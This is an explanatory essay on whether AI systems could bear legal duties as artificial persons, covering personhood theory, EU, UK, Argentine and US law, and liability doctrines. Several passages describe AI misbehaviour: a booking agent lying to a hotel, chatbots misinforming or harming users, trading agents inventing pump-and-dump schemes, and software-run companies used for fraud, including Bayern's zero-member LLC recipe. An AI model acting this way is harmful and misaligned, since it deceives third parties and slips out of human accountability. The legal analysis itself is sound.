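# The legal duties of AI systems as artificial persons, and how society could enforce them

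## What is a legal person, and what does it owe society?

A legal person is an entity that the law allows to hold rights and bear duties in its own name. Lawyers sort legal persons into natural persons, meaning human beings from birth to death, and juridical (or artificial) persons, such as companies, universities, cities and states. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease, owe tax and be sued, whether or not anyone believes it has a mind.

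The usual starting point for the literature on whether an AI system could become a juridical person is a 1992 article by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, according to *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023), an introduction to the field by a legal philosopher. Much of the legal writing since then begins from the worry that an AI system may do harm that no human intended, and that the injured party may find nobody to hold to account. Existing law treats AI systems as tools, and people and companies answer for them. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, Brakel (2026) wants to keep it that way and notes that legislators in several US states have moved to prohibit AI personhood.

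### A bundle that comes apart

Lawyers often describe legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. Different kinds of person can hold different bundles. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, uses this description. The news site Artificial Lawyer quotes the bundle's contents in *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025): owning property, acquiring rights and owing obligations, entering contracts, and suing and being sued in one's own name.

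A newborn has legal rights but no duties that she must perform herself. She can inherit from her father even if he died before her birth, others can make contracts in her name, and a court can award her damages. If she owns a house that is taxed annually, her guardian must see that the tax is paid. Kurki suggests calling such obligations "proxy duties". The law gives her the rest of an adult's legal standing in stages as she grows up, as in the Finnish rules on religious membership. Until a child is 12, her custodians decide. From 12, they need her written consent to any change. From 15, she can join or leave a religious community herself if they agree in writing, and as an adult she decides alone.

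A company has nearly the whole bundle of legal rights and duties from the day it is registered, and it acts through people. Roman law already let cities own property and make contracts in their own names. In the Middle Ages, monks could not own property but monasteries did. Pope Innocent IV explained this by calling the monastery a fictional person, which the Church could not excommunicate. Today, in some countries, one person can set up a company alone. If a vet named Mary founds Mary Inc., she has two names to sign under and two sets of assets and debts, and the creditors of Mary Inc. cannot normally take her house. Kurki calls each such set a "legal platform".

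Even for companies, the rights and duties included in legal personhood vary from place to place. No company votes in elections, but in *Citizens United* the US Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' election spending because they violated the companies' freedom of speech. European human rights doctrine typically gives business companies no such standing. Brakel's claim that corporate personhood stops well short of the vote or free speech is therefore too sweeping about speech.

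In March 2017, New Zealand passed what *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019) describes as the first legislation in the world to declare a river a legal person. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (New Zealand Parliament, 2017) gives the Whanganui River, under the legal name Te Awa Tupua, "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". The river can sue those who harm it. It owns the parts of its bed that the Crown used to own, though not the water, and nobody may sell or mortgage that land while it remains riverbed.

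A river cannot act for itself, so the Act creates an office, Te Pou Tupua, which two people hold jointly. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one and the Crown nominates the other. The office exercises the river's rights, performs its duties and takes responsibility for its liabilities, and the river and the office count as one person for tax purposes. The office-holders are not personally liable as long as they act in good faith and within their functions. The law can therefore impose a duty on an entity that cannot carry it out, such as a river or a newborn, provided that someone else must do so on its behalf.

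Some theorists doubt that the river is a person. Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, asks whether natural areas can hold rights. An earlier book chapter, Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), says that bodies of water cannot, whatever a legislature declares, because they lack ultimate value, meaning that they do not matter for their own sake as a child does. On this view, the Act has created a legal platform separate from the river and named it after the river. This makes little practical difference to someone who wants to sue over pollution or collect a debt.

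### Active and passive persons

Kurki's own theory, the Bundle Theory, defines a legal person as an entity that holds a large number of "incidents" of personhood, though it may lack some of them. Kurki offers it in response to a simpler definition, under which anything with any legal right or duty is a legal person. That definition fits borderline cases poorly. Animal welfare laws arguably give animals some rights, yet lawyers do not normally class a cow as a legal person. In the United States before the Civil War, courts held enslaved people liable for crimes even though the law treated them as property for most purposes.

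The passive incidents are those that even an infant has: protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, freedom from being owned, standing in court, and the status of victim when someone commits a crime against them. The active incidents require an ability to act. They include legal competences, such as the power to make contracts without a representative, and what Kurki calls onerous personhood, which is responsibility under criminal law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and other areas of law. An infant is a purely passive person, while an adult of sound mind is both passive and active.

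Duties in the full sense belong to the active side of legal personhood, and an entity can have them without the rest. Kurki's 2019 chapter gives American slavery as the example of purely onerous personhood, since enslaved people were criminally liable as persons but had few of a person's protections. The precedent is ugly, but it shows that a legal system can impose duties on an entity without first granting it the rights of a citizen.

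For AI, the same chapter separates three contexts in which someone might propose personhood:

- **Ultimate value.** Does the AI system matter for its own sake, so that it should have protections like a child's? In the strongest version, an attempt to shut down a household robot would count as attempted homicide.
- **Responsibility.** Could a self-driving car or a security robot be criminally liable, or liable for damages? This calls for onerous personhood, and damages also require that the system can own something to pay with.
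- **Commerce.** Could it buy, sell and sign contracts? Here the relevant incidents are property and legal competences.

The contexts overlap, because a system that must pay for the harm it does needs assets, and holding assets partly involves it in commerce. But they rest on different grounds. Kurki holds that an AI system without ultimate value can still be a legal person, though only through its capacity to bear duties or to manage assets and contracts. These capacities depend on behaviour. If business partners can rely on a system to adjust its conduct to what it has signed, a contract with it makes sense, whether or not it experiences anything. One can therefore argue for AI duties without settling whether AI systems are conscious.

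Kurki argues that a legislature cannot make just anything a legal person by decree, and gives the counterexample of a sip of coffee taken at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022. An entity can be a passive legal person only if things can go well or badly for it. To be an active legal person, it must also be able to act rationally and intentionally.

### An address for obligations

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose dividing the bundle of rights and duties that makes up personhood still further. They set aside the question of what an AI system really is and ask which obligations it is useful to assign to which system in which setting. They model this on the work of Edella Schlager and the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who split property ownership into separate rights, so that someone entitled to farm a field, for example, need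 not be entitled to sell it. Personhood split in the same way could include what Leibo and colleagues call "sanctionability without suffrage". An AI system could lose its funds for breaching a duty without having a vote or being found conscious.

Leibo and colleagues define personhood as an "addressable" bundle of obligations, made up of what the entity owes others (its responsibilities) and what others owe it (its rights). Addressable means that people can identify the entity, communicate with it and make it face consequences. Humans are addressable through their bodies, names and identity documents, and companies through a register entry, designated agents and a headquarters. An AI system might also have a register entry, or a cryptographic address, which is a digital identifier that others can verify. For responsibilities, Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, under which a court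 can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach, and for rights they draw on the example of the Whanganui River. They are most concerned about AI systems that keep running after their owners have died or disappeared.

For duties, the address is the most useful part of the proposal, because a court cannot summon, fine or close down something it cannot identify. But identifying an AI system does not mean that a penalty will affect it. Brakel argues that nobody knows whether taking money from an AI system does what a fine does to a human being, and that until somebody does, AI responsibility is "a legal fiction with nothing behind it". That conclusion goes too far. When a court arrests a ship and sells it, the sale pays the creditor even though the ship cannot be frightened. Compensation and removal can likewise work on an AI system that fears nothing, though Brakel's doubt does apply to deterrence.

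### Model, instance and agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions over time with little human direction. The Law Commission gives the example of an agent asked to book a holiday, which breaks the goal into steps, picks a destination, looks for rooms within the budget, books flights through a web browser and draws up an itinerary. Agents run on models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which are trained mathematical functions that turn inputs into outputs. A few organisations develop most of the largest models, and many other firms train them further for special purposes and build them into products. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one conversation or task, and many can run at once. An agent consists of one or more instances together with their instructions, stored memories, data and software tools. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein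 and Salib, 2026) points out that a "single" agent is often made up of instances of several different models, and that even one conversation can move between computer chips around the world.

Leibo and colleagues choose the agent as the legal person because it persists, remembers and adapts. They assume that the makers of the underlying models, who are few and easy to identify, already meet their own responsibilities.

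Philosophers disagree about where an AI system's mind would be, if it had one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares views that tie the mind to a single instance with a view that ties it to a character the model sustains across many instances. The parts of a mind spread over many instances would lack psychological connections to each other, while a mind confined to one instance would last only as long as that burst of activity, even though the machinery persists. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a longer list of candidates: the weights (the numbers that training fixes in a model), the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the whole system with its tools and surroundings.

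The law can probably manage with a rough answer, as it did with companies, even though theorists still disagree about what a company is. But the choice matters. If the model were the person, a penalty for one bad booking could fall on every customer who uses the same model. If the instance were the person, it might no longer exist by the time anyone filed a claim.

### What a person owes

In Brakel's short list of obligations, a legal person must pay taxes, honor its contracts and accept liability for negligent or wrongful conduct. A fuller list follows.

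- **Obeying the criminal law.** Nobody has to agree to this duty for it to apply. Most serious crimes also require a state of mind, such as intent, which is an awkward thing to prove about software.
- **Taking care not to injure others.** Someone who fails to take reasonable care and causes harm usually owes compensation. For some dangerous activities and defective products the law imposes strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault.
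- **Keeping contracts.** A person takes on this duty voluntarily, and one who breaks a contract normally has to pay for the other side's loss.
- **Paying taxes.** This presupposes income or property in the person's own name, or a rule like New Zealand's that merges the person with somebody who can pay.
- **Registering and disclosing.** Human beings have their births recorded. Companies must file their names, addresses and directors, and often their accounts, so that strangers know whom they are dealing with.
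- **Submitting to court orders.** A court may order a person to appear, to hand over documents or money, or to stop doing something. The other duties would be worth little without this one.

Several of these duties eventually require payment, which an entity cannot make if it cannot own property. Prohibitions require less, because the entity, or whoever controls it, only has to refrain from the prohibited act.

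### Whether, whose and what then

Suppose the holiday-booking agent, told to keep the price down, gets a discount by telling a hotel that the traveller is a pensioner. The traveller is 35 and knows nothing about it.

The traveller and the company that runs the agent both have a duty not to defraud hotels. Whether the agent could also have that duty depends on whether it can take legal rules into account.

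The law decides whose act the lie was through attribution, which means treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person. Kurki describes a scale of attribution for AI systems. At one end, which Kurki calls assimilation, the law treats anything the system does as the act of its owner or operator. In the middle, some acts count as the system's own. At the other end, nearly all of them do, with exceptions like those for a human who was tricked into wrongdoing.

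The breach could lead to damages for the hotel, a fine, forced changes to the software, or a shutdown. Which of these follows depends partly on where the system falls on another of Kurki's scales, which measures how far the system has a legal platform of its own, separate from its owner's assets and debts.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A legislature could put the duty on the agent and still attribute the lie to the company that runs it. It could also treat the lie as the agent's own and give the agent no assets, so the hotel could hold the agent liable but collect nothing.

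## Does any country treat an AI system as a legal person?

As of December 2026, no country treats an AI system as a legal person. If the holiday-booking agent lies to a hotel, the hotel may have a claim against the traveller or the company that runs the agent, but it cannot sue the agent. In 2017, Saudi Arabia granted "citizenship" to a robot named Sophia, and the Shibuya district of Tokyo granted "residency" to an AI system, but neither grant settled who would pay if the machine injured somebody. The Law Commission mentions both grants and adds that some commentators attribute them to publicity.

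Lawmakers have considered legal personhood for AI systems several times. The European Parliament asked for a study of it and later opposed it, and several US states have forbidden it. Argentina's government has come closest to a working version, with a bill for companies that AI agents would run.

### "Electronic persons" in the European Union

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a directive on civil liability for robots. Parliament cannot propose legislation itself. Paragraph 59 of the resolution lists six options that the Commission should "explore, analyse and consider" (European Parliament, 2017). The last, 59(f), is a special legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

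The other options mostly concern insurance and compensation funds. One would give each robot a registration number in an EU register, where anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the limits on the fund's liability and the names of the contributors. Another would limit the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into such a fund. Combined with 59(f), these options come close to creating a company, with a registered identity, a pool of assets and backers who risk only a limited amount. But the resolution lists them separately, and paragraph 56 rules out electronic personhood for now, placing responsibility with a human "at least at the present stage". It also suggests that the more autonomous a robot is and the longer its training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear.

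In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against the idea. They argued that a legal status for robots could not be modelled on any of three existing kinds. If a robot had the status of a natural person, it would hold human rights, such as the right to dignity, which would clash with the rights of humans. If it had the status of a company, it would need humans to represent and direct it. A trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, also ultimately needs a human. The signatories added that the resolution overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do.

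The argument from human rights fails because paragraph 59(f) proposes a duty to pay for damage and no human rights. The comparison with companies is a better objection. A legislature that made a robot a person would have to say who acts for it when it cannot act for itself, as with the Whanganui River. But that is a drafting task, and it does not show that such a statute could not work. The objection about robots' abilities concerned the machines of 2018 and is now dated.

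The EU's institutions went on to reject a new category of personality, though the Law Commission writes that the EU took no further steps towards one. An expert group that advised the European Commission on liability concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they cause to existing persons. In October 2020 the European Parliament reversed its position and asked for a new liability regime that would begin by making clear that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, accordingly puts its duties on the companies and people that develop, sell and use AI systems. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

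### The United Kingdom: a discussion and a refusal

The Law Commission's 2025 paper raises AI personality as a "perhaps radical" option and makes no recommendation. It says personality might fill gaps where no human or company is clearly responsible, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems themselves a reason to avoid causing harm. It also warns that developers could use AI systems as "liability shields" and that it would be difficult to let an AI system hold enough money to be worth suing. The innovation argument and the concern about shields both follow from protecting developers from liability. Developers who no longer answer for a system's mistakes may well build more, but people injured by the system can no longer sue them.

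The paper mostly discusses how legal personhood for AI might be designed. A spam filter should presumably not be a person, but an AI agent might be, and theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as thresholds. If AI persons had owners, they might want limited liability. English law grants companies limited liability in exchange for registration and disclosure, and the Law Commission thinks AI persons would probably need something similar. Even AI persons without owners would need some form of identification.

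Even if AI systems had legal personality, a court would not know what standard to hold them to. In a professional negligence case, judges ask what a reasonable professional would have done. That test is poorly suited to a system that is better than human professionals in some respects and worse in others. The Law Commission also doubts that any AI system of 2025 was advanced enough to deserve legal personality, though it expects the option to be raised more often as the technology improves.

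The Law Commission's *Fourteenth programme of law reform* (2025) contains ten projects, including one on automated decisions in the public sector, but none on AI personality. *Product liability*, a consultation opened on 8 October 2026 as part of another of the ten projects, proposes to class AI systems as products, for which producers and suppliers are liable.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in a July 2026 legal statement that AI has no legal personality in English law and so cannot owe duties or incur liability, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. The statement is a considered view of existing law, not a statute or a judgment. The taskforce clarifies how English law applies to new technology. It is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, according to Fountain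 Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

Vicarious liability makes one person, such as an employer, answer for another person's wrong. Since an AI system is not a person, the taskforce also concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

If a dishonest clerk had told the lie in the hotel's case, an English court would normally make the clerk's employer pay, however carefully it had supervised the clerk. With an AI agent, the hotel could instead try to show that the company was itself careless, or that it had adopted the agent's statements, authorised them or presented them as its own. The taskforce thinks these grounds make a special liability regime for AI unnecessary. But if everyone took reasonable care, the hotel would have more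 to prove than it would against a clerk's employer, because English law generally imposes no liability without fault outside a limited part of product liability.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentine company law has always assumed that companies involve people. A company's members must be human beings or legal persons that human beings represent, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace that law. Much of the bill deals with ordinary business matters, such as incorporation by digital signature, but it also introduces the *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company.

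According to the definition quoted in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026), an automated company is a company of any recognised type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs neither employees nor other "human resources" for its ordinary operation. Its articles of association must declare the automation, and its name must include the word "Automatizada", which warns anyone about to sign a contract with it. The company answers for its debts with its own assets. The idea came from an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic.

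The legal person in this scheme is the company. The AI agent inside it has no property or debts of its own, so if the agent makes a ruinous purchase, the company owes the money. A supplier seeking payment is still in nearly the same position as if the AI were a legal person with its own bank account. The scheme also resembles the A-corp that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose, a company that humans own and AI agents run.

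The bill creates a second new form, the decentralised autonomous company, or DAO, for organisations that run on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). Although the company is called autonomous, its administrators must be human, and the public register must record when they take up and leave their posts. The company's assets cover any harm its code causes. Administrators are personally liable if they act with intent to harm, abuse their powers or break the law. Only members whose identity has been verified may hold shares.

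Milei and the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the plan in the *Financial Times* in June. They credited the Dutch East India Company, founded on 20 March 1602, with giving the world the limited liability company. They called the machine and the legal entity together "the double helix of modern prosperity" and argued that AI now needs its own legal form, along with competitive taxes and a commitment to leave it unregulated. Abel points out that the Dutch company also took part in the slave trade.

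The history gives some support to the argument for limited liability. Investors put money into risky voyages more readily when they could lose only their stake, and investors in an automated company might do the same. But the Dutch company had human directors and captains, who could be dismissed or brought before a court, so its history offers little support for a company that nobody runs.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan. He had already warned in *Nexus* (2024) that AI systems might gain the legal standing of companies by incorporating and then, in the United States, use companies' freedom of speech to fund politicians. That danger depends on which rights a country gives companies as legal persons. Abel reports that specialists in Argentina called the plan "delirium" and "an irresponsible and dangerous idea". According to the legal news site Diario Judicial (2026),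 the most delicate problem is how to attribute intention and responsibility, and how to prove anything, when a business has no human operators.

Sturzenegger told the Senate on 24 June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). By August the government was making concessions. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced changes to the bill in a committee meeting. It would now require a responsible human or legal person, and the administrative body would have to include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. El Día concluded that a company with no human participation was no longer under consideration.

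That conclusion may be premature. Bullrich spoke of having natural persons responsible, but a company can meet a requirement for a "human or legal person". Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by an Argentine law firm, notes that the bill would also let single-member companies take part in other single-member companies. One automated company might therefore answer for another, unless the final text says that the responsible company cannot itself be automated or that a human must ultimately be responsible.

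A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, also covers automated companies. Its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, refers to "human responsibility". The government's bill was still in committee on 2 October 2026.

### American states that forbid it

In 2022, Idaho became the first US state to deny personhood by statute to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's list also includes bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Judging by these lists, the legislators were at least as worried about rivers gaining legal personhood, like New Zealand's Whanganui, as about AI.

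| State | Measure | What it denies AI | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law of 2022 | Personhood | Not addressed |
| North Dakota | Law of 2023 | A place in the legal definition of "person" | Not addressed |
| Utah | Law of 2024 | Any grant or recognition of personhood by public bodies | Not addressed in this law |
| Ohio | House Bill 469, introduced in 2025 | Personhood, property, marriage and company office | Owners and users, and developers for defects |

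The three enacted laws only deny AI systems legal personhood. Under Idaho's statute, an AI agent is not a person, so someone cheated by one must find another defendant. Utah partly addressed this problem in a separate law the same year. Under its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, a business accused of breaking consumer protection law cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement. That rule helps a customer who was lied to more than the ban on personhood does.

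An Ohio bill would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. An AI system's owner or user would be responsible for harm it causes, and its developer could be liable for design defects. Courts could hold a parent company liable if it set up a subsidiary to escape liability. A Kentucky proposal from September 2026 would also forbid AI personhood.

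Denying legal personhood to AI changes little by itself, since no state had granted it. The bans would have practical effect if a court tried to recognise an AI system as a person without legislation, or if a city tried to do so. They have much less effect on software that controls an existing legal person.

### The way in through company law

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern described this route in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a popular American form of business whose owners, the "members", can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern's recipe uses that freedom:

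1. One person founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement provides that the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and some money to the company.
4. The founder resigns. The company now has no members, and the software's outputs determine what it buys, sells and signs.

On this account, the software is still not a legal person, but it can act through one, the LLC. If the software "decides" to rent a server or to sue, the LLC is legally the party that rents or sues.

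The last step is the weak point. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, and adds that two LLCs could avoid it by owning each other, so that neither is ever without a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI regulation, rejected this reading of the statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). A court might well agree with Scherer, since legislators who wrote rules for members probably did not have a memberless company in mind. The dispute may matter less than it seems, though, because no statute requires an owner to pay attention, and a founder who stays on as a member but never interferes leaves the software with almost as much control.

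Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in business law, accepted Bayern's argument and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argues that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, because their advantage over companies run by humans is greatest there. Software can manage a fraud without risking prison as a human manager would, and anyone who profits from the fraud can keep a distance from it. Incorporation makes matters worse because it lets the software open accounts and make contracts under a respectable name, and nothing shows the other party that no human is in charge.

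LoPucki also thinks bans would fail. States and countries earn fees and business by attracting companies, so some will offer permissive rules, and a company can move its registration quickly and cheaply. Courts in the United States usually apply the law of the state of registration to a company's internal affairs, including who may manage it. If Ohio banned AI managers, an LLC registered in another state could therefore still do business in Ohio under software control. Such control would also be hard to detect, because American authorities often do not know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to change that in 2021 by requiring most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

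Later events partly support LoPucki's argument. In 2021 Wyoming began to register DAOs as LLCs and allowed them to describe themselves as "algorithmically managed". Argentina's government presented its bill, together with low taxes and light regulation, as a way to attract the AI industry, which is the kind of competition LoPucki had in mind. But less than three months after sending the bill to Congress, the government promised to add a responsible person, under pressure from its own senators and legal experts. Competition for companies gives a government a reason to permit software control, but domestic politics can give it a stronger reason to require a responsible person.

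## Why not hold only the people behind the AI responsible?

Almost every AI system has a company that built it and a person or business that chose to use it. They can test the system, monitor it and switch it off. They keep what it earns, and they usually have some money. A law that makes them pay for the harm it does compensates victims and gives the people in control a reason to be careful. Under such a law, courts don't have to work out what the software was aiming to do, or where one AI system ends and the next begins. Anyone who wants to put duties on AI systems themselves has to show that this arrangement is incomplete.

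Holding only the people behind an AI system responsible also requires little new law. Victims can already sue them under negligence, vicarious liability, agency law and product liability, though each has a weakness when the system acts with little direction.

### Negligence and vicarious liability

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the loss. The best-known AI negligence case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, concerned a few hundred dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications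 after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. The customer, Moffatt, won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

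The case is too limited to count as a general ruling against AI personhood. A small-claims decision binds no other court. It was also an easy case, because anyone who lets a chatbot answer questions about fares can foresee that it will sometimes get them wrong. An agent that works alone for days may do things that are much harder to foresee, and a defendant in negligence is normally liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm.

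California has dealt with part of this problem. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a company can still argue that nobody could have expected the AI to do what it did. In practice, that may be close to the argument the section bans. The section also creates no new claim, so the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

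Vicarious liability would spare the victim much of that work, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it does not apply to the acts of an AI system. *The Phantom Agent*, a May 2026 article by Gervais and Nay, however, lists the American version of the doctrine among the existing rules that can assign an AI system's conduct to a human or company.

The doctrine has limits even for human employees, because the wrong must fall within the scope of the job. Arbel and colleagues cite a 1995 case in which the California Supreme Court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault. If courts treated AI agents like employees, they would face the same question. The agent that lied to the hotel about the traveller's age was doing its job, though badly, because it had been told to save money. An agent that abandons its task and attacks a stranger is more like the hospital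 employee, and its employer might owe nothing unless the employer had also been careless.

### Contracts and products

Agency law decides when one party's acts bind another, and the law here is fairly settled. Two American statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, expressly allow "electronic agents" to make contracts without a human watching. According to Gervais and Nay, the user supplies the necessary intention by deciding to deploy the system. Contract law does not depend on private thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller claimed to have been joking, because the seller's words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer.

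Under this rule, if the holiday-booking agent reserves a non-refundable room, the traveller owes the hotel for it. The rule protects the hotel only if it reasonably relied on the agent's order. A hotel that sold the agent 400 rooms for one traveller could hardly claim that it did.

Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can be held liable for the harm it causes, often without proof of fault. American courts traditionally classed software as information or a service, which put it outside these rules, but Gervais and Nay observe that courts in recent AI cases have begun to examine chatbots as designed products. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous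 and that it reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in such cases usually plead both strict liability and negligence, so that they can still win if the judge decides that a chatbot is not a product.

Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that a bill called A5607 would give chatbot providers a legal duty to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users. Providers would be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, and even if somebody else had delivered the chatbot to the user. The bill covers businesses that offer chatbots as well as developers. It follows a model law by three advocacy groups that treats chatbots as products, not people. Members introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and in mid-November it was before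 the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation but give a defence to companies that made reasonable efforts.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. They can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

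Both measures leave out many likely victims. A5607 concerns injury to users, which does not include a hotel deceived by someone else's agent. The EU directive compensates only human beings, for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, and does not cover purely financial losses. The victims of AI agents will often not be users of the system, and many will be businesses that have only lost money. Their main legal routes to compensation remain negligence and, if courts extend it, vicarious liability.

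### Legal effect without legal personality

Gervais and Nay use these scattered doctrines to argue against AI personhood. They distinguish an AI system's status (whether it is a legal person) from the attribution of its conduct and from governance (how the law should manage the risks AI systems create). They argue that a court can decide attribution without changing the system's status.

Holding only the people behind an AI responsible is difficult under the many legal rules that depend on intent, because there may be no human who intended what the AI agent did. Gervais and Nay reply that courts use intent to decide when a promise binds, who deserves blame and who should guard against a risk, and that this has never required looking inside a mind. Juries infer a defendant's intention from what the defendant did. Courts convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent.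 If an agent's conduct is purposeful enough, a court could treat it as intentional for a particular rule and then attribute it to the company that deployed the agent.

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to show that agents behave purposefully enough for this to matter. They tested whether an agent keeps to its objective despite a series of failures, and whether it comes up with bargaining strategies nobody programmed. They report evidence of both.

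*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, a 2024 essay by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, describes AI programs as agents that create risks but lack intentions. When an actor has no intentions, the law can either ascribe some to it or judge its behaviour by an objective standard, usually what would have been reasonable. Ayres and Balkin favour the objective standard and would hold the people and companies that use AI responsible. A court would then ask, instead of whether the booking agent "meant" to deceive the hotel, whether a reasonable business would have let an agent send such a message unchecked.

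Gervais and Nay cite the essay as an example of the view that AI systems cannot have intentions and that responsibility must always lead back to a human. They think people who hold this view underestimate how freely the law already constructs intent. The disagreement changes little in most civil cases, because the company pays either way, but it matters for rules that apply only to intentional acts.

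Holding only people responsible could leave some market manipulation unpunished. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by David Byrd, *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, in which AI agents trained to trade stocks developed pump-and-dump strategies although no human had asked for them. In a pump-and-dump scheme, a trader artificially drives up a stock's price and then sells to people drawn in by the rise. American law on manipulation generally requires proof of intent or something near it. If a trading firm's staff wanted only profits, and the software has no legally recognised intent, a prosecutor may be unable to prove the offence against anybody. The EU's market abuse rules define manipulation largely by its effect on prices and the signals it sends, so a firm can breach them without meaning to. The gap therefore comes from how some legislatures defined the offence, and they could close it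 by changing the definition, without making trading agents legal persons.

### The risk of a shield

Opponents of AI personhood also prefer human responsibility because AI persons could become the "liability shields" that the Law Commission mentioned. Whoever controls an AI person could give it risky work and little money, so a victim who won a judgment against it would have little or nothing to collect.

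Governments, too, can create a legal person without being liable for its debts. More than twenty governments set up the International Tin Council to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and its creditors sued the member governments in London. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts.

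Companies already pose this danger, and plaintiffs respond by suing the people behind them as well. In a June 2026 complaint about harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable along with the company. If an AI person had no directors, plaintiffs would have no one else to sue unless the law kept its owner or developer liable.

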